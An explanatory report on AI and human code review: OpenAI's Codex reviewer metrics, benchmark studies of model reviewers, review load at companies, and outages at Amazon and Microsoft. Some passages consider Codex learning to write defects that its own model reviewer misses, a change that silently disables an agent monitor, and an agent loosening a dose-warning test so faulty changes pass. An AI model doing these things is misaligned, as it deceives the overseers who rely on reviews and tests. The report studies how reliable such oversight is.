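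The rules also need protection because AGENTS.md is an ordinary file in the repository, and a pull request that removes a dose warning could also remove the rule about dose warnings. Srikanth advises teams to review changes to the rules. For safety-critical folders, a named person should have to approve those changes. He describes the tool as an additional reviewer and leaves hard enforcement to tests, branch protections and required approvals.

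### What the deployment figures measure

More than 80% of the reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

These figures mostly concern precision. Out of 1,000 pull requests written by Codex, the reviewer would comment on 360 and pass 640 without comment. The figures above would all be the same whether those 640 contained five missed defects or a hundred.

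The share of comments that lead to a change is a rough measure even of precision. An author may agree with a comment but put off the fix, or dismiss a correct comment too quickly. An author may also accept a mistaken comment because making the change is easier than investigating the comment, especially when Codex can make the change.

Trębacz and colleagues' only evidence on missed defects is that they saw fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix. They give no figure, and the measure includes only defects that somebody noticed. A change that silently turned off an agent monitor could therefore have counted as a success.

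The 46% and 53% figures are also indirect evidence on whether Codex evades its own reviewer. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it could learn to write code with problems that the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean, direct measure of this. As a proxy, they compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues on code written by Codex and on code written by people. They conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

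This is weak reassurance, because the 46% figure is based only on the reviewer's comments, and any defects Codex had learned to hide from the reviewer would produce none. The reviewer would comment less often on Codex's pull requests if Codex were hiding defects, or if it had become a better programmer. OpenAI would need known defects in code written by Codex to tell which had happened.

### Recall and the computing budget

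OpenAI did run one test with known defects. It collected comments that an earlier model reviewer had made on OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed as correct. It then ran GPT-5.1-Codex on the same code with different computing budgets and measured how many of the known defects the newer reviewer found.

The reviewer caught a large share of the serious issues even with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code. More computing power mainly reduced false alarms and improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration matters because the value-of-a-finding rule depends on an accurate estimate of P(correct) from the reviewer.

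Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer needs few resources because refuting code can take less work than writing it. Writing a correct change can require a broad search for a solution, while a reviewer needs only one good idea about what might be wrong and a way to check it. For example, a reviewer could reject the faster dose-entry screen after finding a single excessive dose that triggers no warning.

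The saving applies only to finding a defect. To justify a clean review, the reviewer has to consider all the ways the change could fail, and a small compute budget gives it less time to do so. Clean reviews of safety-critical code therefore need the most computing.

At every budget, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the known issues in code written by Codex than in human-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. A company that saves money by giving each review less computing would lose the most recall on model-written code, which its staff are least likely to have read closely. The test doesn't explain the gap. Codex's mistakes may be subtler than a person's, or the misunderstanding that caused them may also lead the reviewer to miss them.

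The test set is limited to issues that an earlier OpenAI reviewer found and people then confirmed, so the test measures how well the new reviewer finds what its predecessor found. If both models overlook the same kind of defect, the test set omits it and overstates the new reviewer's recall.

### Reliance on a clean review

The over-reliance that Trębacz and colleagues warn about had already begun when she gave her talk. She said that people were treating the review as verification and assuming that code was safe to deploy once the reviewer approved it, and she worried about losing human scepticism. OpenAI tracks how often problems get through as a rough measure of the damage, which she didn't consider large at the time.

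Tuning for precision may make this worse. Developers learn to trust the reviewer because its comments are usually right, and it is natural to extend that trust to its clean reviews. But the safety of a clean review depends on recall, and OpenAI gave up a little recall to make the comments more accurate. More accurate comments could therefore make developers overconfident in code the reviewer didn't flag.

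By July 2026, OpenAI's weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Srikanth, who warns that code review can quickly become the bottleneck. An engineer with twice as many changes to approve has even more reason to rely on the automated reviewer without checking the code.

### Security review in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI released Codex Security, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). It grew out of Aardvark, an agent OpenAI had been testing with a small group of customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026).

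Codex Security first writes a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The team can edit this description. Codex Security then looks for vulnerabilities and, where possible, tries to exploit them in an isolated copy of the system. According to OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include SAST*, it works out what a piece of code is supposed to guarantee and tries to break that guarantee. It doesn't necessarily rely on a programmer's note that the code is safe.

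This testing partly eases the trade-off between recall and precision by using computing time to check a suspicion before a developer sees it. This raises P(correct) and reduces the work of human checking. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the rate of false alarms fell by more than half during the trial period. The same approach could help a pump company investigate suspicions that are 30% likely to be correct, if it has a realistic copy of the pump to test them on.

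In the 30 days before the release, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of code changes) and reported 792 critical vulnerabilities. OpenAI presents the low rate of critical issues, fewer than 0.1% of commits, as a sign that the agent finds serious problems without much noise. But an agent that missed most of the serious problems would also report a low rate.

OpenAI has since extended the product. *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (Daws, 2026) reports that teams can request a security review on a pull request, as they would an ordinary code review, and that by September 2026 a cloud version reviewed new commits continuously. For critical systems, OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* recommends a deep scan, which repeats the analysis and uses more computing. A company can also make the review a blocking check that fails when a finding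 reaches a chosen severity. OpenAI still wants people to make the consequential decisions.

Under the sample instructions in OpenAI's *Review code changes for security*, a model that finds no issues must list the security-sensitive parts it reviewed and any gaps in its coverage. Such a list would be useful from any model reviewer because a person could check it against the log. OpenAI also advises teams to begin with advisory comments and adjust the instructions before making the review a required check.

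A security review covers only part of what makes code safe. Codex Security might reasonably ignore a faster screen that skips a dose warning, because no attacker is involved. The disabled agent monitor is closer to the tool's purpose, since the sample instructions mention changes to shared security controls.

OpenAI's security agent, Aardvark, found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, got a much lower figure when it tested Codex as a code reviewer on changes connected with past incidents. Its engineers judged that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in more than 10 cases, about 22% of those examined, according to the blog post *AI Code Review at Scale*.

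The two tests used different tools and different kinds of defect, so the gap doesn't mean one tool is four times better. Datadog's sample was also small, and its engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which may have made the feedback look more helpful than it would have at the time. But the defects in the sample had all got past the company's existing checks and caused real trouble, and a maker of safety-critical software most needs a new reviewer to catch defects like these.

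## Outside tests of model reviewers

Datadog could count missed defects because it already knew which changes had led to incidents. Other researchers can do the same by testing model reviewers on code they already know to be faulty or correct. Their results are much less favorable than OpenAI's deployment figures, but most concern models that are now about a year old or older, and very few concern safety-critical code.

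### Judging code against a written requirement

The aircraft rules require checking whether code complies with its requirements. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on a similar task. The study used more than 700 small Python tasks from three public collections: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written description, a correct solution and a faulty one. Without running the code or seeing any tests, the models had to decide whether a solution met the description.

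Jin and Chen tried three sets of instructions. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and another added a brief explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and corrected code. On HumanEval, the shortest and longest instructions gave these results:

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Correct code rejected: with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | Faulty code accepted: with explanation and fix |
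|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Even with the simplest instructions, all five models rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised that share for every model, and on MBPP it led GPT-4o to reject 87.9% of correct code. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. On HumanEval, it made Mistral's model more lenient, more than doubling the share of faulty programs the model accepted, to 14.6%.

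Jin and Chen think that asking a model for a fix makes it assume there is something to fix. The order of the steps in the longest instructions fits this view. They put the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't affect the verdict. The instructions themselves still could, because two of the three steps describe what to do after a "no", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer.

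GPT-4o did catch more faulty code with the longer, stricter instructions. If a company sent it 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and the HumanEval rates held, the model would catch about 49 of the faulty changes with the short instructions and wrongly reject about 249 sound ones. With the long instructions, it would catch all 50 and wrongly reject about 695.

The company therefore catches roughly one more defect but gets about 446 more false alarms. At half an hour each, as in the earlier example, these take 223 hours. By this calculation, catching the defect is still worthwhile if it would otherwise take up 1,000 hours. But 93% of the rejections would be wrong, so engineers would probably stop reading them carefully.

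Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the reason the model gave. In almost half (48.2%), the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without naming an input that would trigger it. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. They suggest making the model cite the exact requirement and give an input for which the code produces the wrong output. This would also make an objection much quicker to check.

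The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it accepted the code while describing a defect in it, and a monitor that recorded only the verdict would miss that warning. When the models correctly rejected faulty code, they described the symptom correctly more than 90% of the time, but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. GPT-4o graded these explanations, so the figures are approximate.

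Changing a model's instructions can reduce how often it rejects correct code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested instructions that had models summarise what a program should do, describe what the code does, and then compare the two. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct code rose from 52.4% to 85.4%. However, the study measured only how often models accepted correct code, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. A pump company would also need to know how many faulty programs the model accepts under the new instructions.

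### Testing the proposed fix

In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen treat the model's fix as a claim that can be tested. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, their filter runs both versions. It uses the task's own tests and extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. There are four main outcomes:

- **The original fails and the fix passes.** The objection stands.
- **Both pass and behave the same on the extra tests.** The fix was unnecessary, so the filter overturns the rejection.
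- **The original passes and the fix fails.** The model has broken working code, so the filter overturns the rejection.
- **Both fail.** The extra tests may demand too much, so the filter falls back on the task's own tests and asks the model to judge again in light of the failures. If two more rounds don't settle the matter, the original verdict stands.

The average rate of wrong rejections across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Four of the five models also accepted more faulty code, by up to 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4o accepted no faulty HumanEval programs under the long instructions and three (1.8%) with the filter.

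The filter requires tests that capture what the code should do and a way to run the code. The benchmarks came with both. A pump company would need a pump or a realistic simulator, and would have to run two versions of the software for every objection that included a fix. It would also have to pay for generating the extra tests and for any further rounds of judgement.

The larger problem is that weak tests can cause the filter to discard a correct objection. Suppose the reviewer flags that the faster dose-entry screen lets delivery start before the warning appears, and proposes a fix that makes delivery wait for the warning. If no test enters an excessive dose and presses "start" immediately, both versions pass and behave identically in the tests, so the filter discards an objection that could have prevented the recall.

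A faulty fix can have the same result. The reviewer might be right about the warning but propose a fix that freezes the screen. The original code passes the tests and the fix fails, so the filter accepts the original, even though a failed fix is weak evidence of whether the problem exists.

For safety-critical code, it would be safer to let the tests confirm objections but not dismiss them. A confirmed objection could block the merge at once, and an unconfirmed one could go to an engineer with the test results attached. This would save less time, but an objection could no longer be dismissed because of a gap in the tests. The filter also can't catch defects the model accepts, because it runs only after a rejection.

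### Review agents on public pull requests

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when review agents comment on real projects, which small exercises don't show. It covers 3,109 pull requests from a public collection of AI-written changes on GitHub. The main comparison is limited to changes that had received comments but no formal approval, dismissal or request for changes.

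Projects merged 68.4% of the 1,176 changes that only people had reviewed, and 45.2% of the 281 that only agents had reviewed. Part of the gap is because a larger share of the agent-reviewed changes were still open. Among changes that projects had merged or closed, the merge rates were 76% and 56%.

Chowdhury and colleagues then examined comments on the 98 agent-reviewed changes that projects had closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it raised a serious matter such as a crash, a security flaw or a design problem. They identified these comments by searching for keywords and checking the matches by hand. In 60.2% of the changes, no more than 30% of the comments were useful. For GitHub's Copilot, the average share of useful comments was about 20%.

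The paper concludes that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but its evidence is weak because it did not measure comments on the 127 agent-reviewed changes that projects merged. Those comments may have been just as noisy. The agents studied also include specialised security scanners. GitHub's own scanner reviewed 36 of the 98 changes, so the results don't describe only general-purpose model reviewers.

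Merge rates can show that changes reviewed only by agents are more likely to stall or be abandoned, but not that the agents caused this. Maintainers are more likely to comment on changes they want, so human comments may partly be a sign of interest. Merge rates also don't measure missed defects. An agent's merge rate would fall if it correctly warned people about bad code, and might rise if it missed every defect.

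### Finding known defects

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured missed defects more directly. The researchers took bugs that open-source Python projects had fixed, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and gave that pull request to a model reviewer. Their main test contains 174 such pull requests, each with one known defect.

The best reviewers, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Each reviewed a change and then searched again for what it had missed. The repeated search helped all four models that Pereira and colleagues tried it on. The two best reviewers found 46% and 49% of the high-severity defects, compared with 27% and 26% of the medium-severity ones.

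Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only about 14 of the 174 (8.1%), even though 78.0% of its comments were useful. A company that judged it by developers' reactions could easily think it was working well. OpenAI's figure of more than 80% positive reactions also doesn't measure how much its reviewer missed.

All of these defects had already got past whatever review the project did at the time, so the test doesn't show that models find fewer defects than people do. A model that catches a third of what everyone else missed is very useful as an additional reviewer. If it replaced the existing reviewers, it would let two thirds of these defects through, and the test can't show how many of the defects that people normally catch it would also miss.

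GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini worked from the diff and could not run code or use other tools, so a reviewer with OpenAI's level of access might do better. The bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores. AI models judged whether each comment identified the defect. On a sample of 60 comments, one of these judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 71.7% of the time.

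*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on reviews that continue over several rounds of changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had fairly balanced precision and recall, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 reported defects sparingly and had consistently low recall. Performance also depended on the programming language, with most models' recall dropping sharply on TypeScript and C#. A company that writes pump software in C therefore shouldn't assume that results on Python code apply to its own.

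GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025. There appear to be no comparable public results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 as code reviewers. Given how much models improved in 2026, the best current reviewers may well find far more than a third of these defects. But a company that wants to rely on one would have to measure its recall itself, because it has no outside figure.

### Embedded and safety-critical code

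The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a closer match for embedded software because it is written mostly in C and controls hardware directly. Kernel developers have an AI reviewer called Sashiko, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro in spring 2026. At its launch, its developer, Roman Gushchin, reported that it had found 53% of an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs.

False alarms soon drew complaints. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026), a kernel maintainer wrote that he would not want the reviews by email until the false-alarm rate came down. The launch announcement itself called for a vetted set of correct changes on which to measure false alarms. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) complained about the noise and objected even more strongly to the bot issuing a "reviewer's statement of oversight", which in his view only a human can make.

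Gushchin (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, explained that current models have trouble looking for several kinds of problem at once. A model that spots a memory leak may overlook a locking fault. Locking keeps parts of a program that run at the same time from interfering with each other. Sashiko therefore reviews each patch several times from different angles, using about 3.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) on average. Complex locking faults remained very hard even for the best models he had used. This is worrying for a device like a pump, where one part of the program may be delivering a drug while another checks for alarms.

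In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe a coding assistant for C and C++ that they built with the car industry supplier AUMOVIO. Developers can run its "verify" tool on any code themselves, so the agent that wrote the code can't skip the check. Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks on active production projects and reported using "verify" more than its other tools.

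But the study counted violations of coding rules, not how many defects the assistant missed. Its checkers used simple text patterns that can't follow data through a program. The generated C code scored better than code AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to what the checkers reward and don't claim the generated code was better.

Very few public tests appear to measure how many defects model reviewers miss in embedded, automotive, medical or aerospace code. A maker of safety-critical software therefore has to extrapolate from tests on web frameworks and programming exercises, or plant defects in its own code and count how many the reviewer misses.

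### Why one correct answer is weak evidence

If the pump company runs its own test, it won't learn much from a single success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

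Weaker models were far less consistent. For one of the 18 models, the share of question sets it solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time.

The exam is only an indirect guide to code review. The model answers each question in a single exchange, without tools, and every question has a known answer, whereas a reviewer may spend many steps searching a repository for a problem that might not exist. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but code is text. Kelly and colleagues built the question sets from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates don't represent ordinary work. A reviewer could be more or less consistent than these scores suggest.

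Diagnosing software failures is closer to a reviewer's work. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports three runs each of a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, on such cases. Luna was inconsistent on 32% to 36% of the cases, depending on the method, solving them in some runs but not all. Sol was inconsistent on only 7% to 8%. The share of cases solved at least once was just 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, so its main advantage was consistency. Newer code reviewers may likewise be more consistent than older ones.

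The pump company could use the exam's design by planting the lost dose warning defect in four slightly different versions of the code, having the model review each version four times, and counting the versions in which it catches the defect every time. A demonstration in which the model finds the defect once would be equivalent to only one of these 16 reviews.

Running several reviews and keeping every finding can offset some of this inconsistency, and Gushchin says it meaningfully improves Sashiko's reviews. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, relies on a similar idea. It concedes that a model may silently approve code that an unsure human would have questioned, and may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. Its main answer is to require several independent agents, potentially based on different models, to agree before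 a change is approved.

Using several reviewers helps only if they miss different defects. Three reviewers that each independently find a third of the defects would together find about 70%, but three that find the same third would do no better than one. The company can check how much their findings overlap by planting defects and recording each reviewer's findings separately.

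## Human review under load at a software company and at Amazon

For most companies, the obvious second check on a model reviewer is a person, but AI also gives people much more code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through this change for 28 months.

The company, which the study doesn't name, has several hundred engineers and sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company didn't cap spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

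### Comparing developers with their own past

Developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the tools' effect. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This method is called difference-in-differences, and it is "staggered" because developers adopted AI at different times.

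Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 when she starts using AI, a factor of 1.30. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 22, a factor of 1.10, perhaps because everyone is responding to the new target. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives 1.18, so the method's estimate of AI's effect is an 18% increase.

The basic equation works with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

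log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + β₁ × (uses AI this month) + β₂ × (after the target) + error

The estimate for β₁ was 0.354, an average increase of about 42%. A stricter version, which compares developers only with colleagues in the same month, gave about 22%. The effect grew as developers used AI more. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46% at the level of use in April 2026.

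The method assumes that without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But developers chose when to start, and if some began working longer hours in the same month, the method would overstate the tools' benefit.

The study's main findings about review are company-wide trends, so they show what happened as AI use grew but can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in how the company worked.

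### More code for each reviewer

By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These figures imply that at least 16% of pull requests had an AI review and no human one. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. If nobody checked those reviews afterward, the model was working without oversight.

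The remaining human reviews became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half of all pull requests. Because the total grew so much, the change looks different in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests the company produced at the start, the shares work out roughly as follows:

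| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many changes as before and commenting on more of them. But they couldn't keep up, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, so the data can't show how many silent approvals were rubber stamps. But it would be surprising if reviewers had carefully read twice as many changes without finding more to comment on.

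Some evidence suggests that reviewers did not simply approve AI code without scrutiny. After the target was in place, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

However, in 2026 the slowest tenth of changes with a written human review took at least about 73 hours from first edit to merge, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by giving a smaller share of its changes a written human review.

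### Reverts and rare defects

He and colleagues did not find the increase in undone or repaired changes that would be expected if weaker review had let many more defects through. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost as much. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

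This is reasonable evidence against a sudden, widespread drop in quality, but it provides very little information about rare, severe defects, which matter most in safety-critical code.

Suppose the company merges 50,000 pull requests, of which 1,000 (2%) are reverts, and weaker review then doubles severe defects from five to ten. Even if the company found and reverted every one, the revert rate would rise only from 2% to 2.01%, a difference that ordinary monthly variation would hide.

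The study looked for follow-up fixes only within 7 or 14 days of a merge, so it may have missed severe defects that become noticeable only under an unusual combination of conditions. Many of the changes that skipped human review also came near the end of the study, which left little time for any defects in them to surface.

A low revert rate can also reflect which changes a company exempts from human review. Meta reviews some low- and medium-risk changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that the automatically reviewed changes had about a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. Part of that gap, and perhaps most of it, must come from choosing safer changes for automatic review.

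He and colleagues accept that their measures leave out defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and say they can't rule out harm to quality. A pump company would need to record each severe defect, trace it to the change that introduced it and note who reviewed that change. With only a few cases a year, the company would still need a long time to learn whether review had become less safe.

### Unreviewed pull requests on GitHub

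Public projects on GitHub provide a much larger sample, but the results depend heavily on how researchers count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular projects. Of these, 20,621 (61%) had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16%.

Many projects review little of anyone's code, so the 61% figure alone doesn't show that developers check AI code less than human code. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, Duma and colleagues found that 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 34.5% of the human-written ones. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

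In those projects, about 26% of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people are evaluating the code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined how often pull requests were merged without human review in 2,860 projects. The gap between agents' and humans' pull requests depended on how much weight each project got. When all the pull requests were pooled, the rate for agents was over 50% in mid-2025, compared with about 14% for humans. But in the median project, the rate was close to zero for both groups in every month.

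The difference arises because a few projects can dominate a pooled figure. If one project merges 900 agent-written changes without review and nine others merge ten each, all with review, 91% of the changes are unreviewed, but the average rate across the ten projects is 10% and the median is zero. When Agarwal and colleagues gave every project equal weight over the whole period, the averages were 34.5% for agents' changes and 30.5% for human ones.

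The pooled gap also closed over time. By February 2026, about 12% of agents' merged changes had no human review, slightly below the rate for humans' merged changes.

A pump company can learn little about its own practice from any of these averages. The pooled figure is more useful for estimating how much unreviewed AI code is entering public software, while the median better describes a typical project.

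It is harder to tell whether the review was independent. In an average project, the person who opened the pull request was the only one who examined 40.1% of the agents' merged changes, compared with 21.5% of human-written changes. That person is a separate reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent counts as a tool. For safety-critical code, treating the agent as a tool seems safer and is closer to the aircraft rules on independence.

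Projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects were judging which changes were risky. A change to a test can't harm a user directly, but it can weaken a check that every later change has to pass. If an agent loosened the test for a pump's dose warning, a later faulty change to the dose-entry screen could pass.

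### Amazon's outages and the reported approval rule

In March 2026, Amazon appeared to respond to the same pressure by requiring more human approval. Its retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with generative AI among the incidents' characteristics. According to the note, the company had not fully established safeguards for new uses of the technology. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, based on the same reporting, says that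 junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames the scale of the damage on its own systems, which let one user error spread further than it should have. It also denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

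The internal documents are harder to dismiss. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. They may have done so to correct the note or to avoid embarrassment. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the site's most critical parts. The evidence is fairly good that some people at Amazon saw AI-assisted changes as part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the approval rule ever took effect.

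Amazon gave a similar explanation for an earlier interruption to one of its cloud services, in December 2025. The Financial Times had linked that incident to AI, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Even by Amazon's account, permissions determined how much damage a mistake could do.

If Amazon's account of the March incident is right, a person made the change, so a rule about AI-written code wouldn't have applied. A rule covering any AI-assisted change would have, but the senior engineer would still have had to notice that the advice came from an outdated page.

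### Scrutiny or signatures

Whatever Amazon did, other companies may be considering the same rule. Its value depends largely on how much time senior engineers have for review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an active developer opened about 44 pull requests in April 2026, or roughly ten a week. A senior engineer who approves the work of five such developers would receive about 50 changes a week. If she spends ten hours a week on them, she has about 12 minutes for each.

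A reviewer with twelve minutes is unlikely to find that a faster dose-entry screen has disabled a warning defined in another file, though that may be enough time to review a small change to a web page. Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Roytburg reports that most of the 14,000 people in the October round were middle managers, so the cuts may not have reduced the number of senior engineers by much, but they probably did not make experienced staff easier to find.

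People often accept automated advice without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. He and colleagues cite earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley and by Lee and See, and warn that over-reliance tends to grow when people can't keep up with the systems they supervise. Amazon's account of the engineer and the wiki looks like an ordinary case of over-reliance. The senior engineer would be at risk of the same bias if the change reached her with a confident explanation and a clean review from a model.

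Human review may get worse with repetition. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that projects were reviewing a growing share of agents' changes. Both could be true if more changes are reviewed but each review becomes less demanding.

The best evidence for the rule is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). It found that people who saw themselves as accountable for decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Putting a senior engineer's name on each change could have that effect.

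However, the finding is about people who feel accountable, and signing off on a change doesn't guarantee that an engineer will feel that way. An engineer who approves 50 changes a week may assume that the author, the tests and the model reviewer have already done the checking. The author may also take less care because someone senior will look at the change. Reviewers at the company in the first study absorbed their extra load through silent approvals, which suggests that most additional approvals would also be silent.

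A blanket rule therefore seems likely to add approvals without adding much careful review. A rule limited to the most critical code, closer to the reported "controlled friction", would be more likely to improve review because senior engineers would have fewer changes to check and more time for each.

Using AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging than those who didn't. If that effect persists in daily work, a company that relies on AI today could, in ten years, have fewer people who can do a senior engineer's review.

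Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly in companies that develop frontier models. Independent auditors would select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The audits would cover only a sample. If the responsible people would fail on a quarter of all work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ = 0.99). If they would fail on only 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

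The pump company could use the same method on its approvals. An engineer who approved the faster dose-entry screen should be able to explain what makes the warning appear before delivery starts. Planting defects in some changes awaiting approval would be a more direct test, as long as the company removed the defects before release.

### Two outages in November 2026

Human review is also an imperfect standard for judging a model. On November 12 and 13, 2026, two major failures occurred in systems that had gone through their owners' normal procedures, and both owners said AI was not the cause.

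Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the loss of email and other services to a latent defect in the version of Windows on its network gateway servers. The defect came from a fix that Microsoft first deployed in July. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the update reached servers worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without any visible problem.

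Under certain loads, the fix caused lock contention, in which parts of a program delay each other while waiting for the same resource. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly run its load tests on weaker hardware. On November 12, traffic from its Teams service moved to the affected servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was unavailable. At peak hours in North America, the servers began to lock up.

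The outage lasted almost 24 hours. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*, Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one from months earlier, so engineers had to develop a new update. A study that looked for repairs within 14 days would have counted the July fix as a success.

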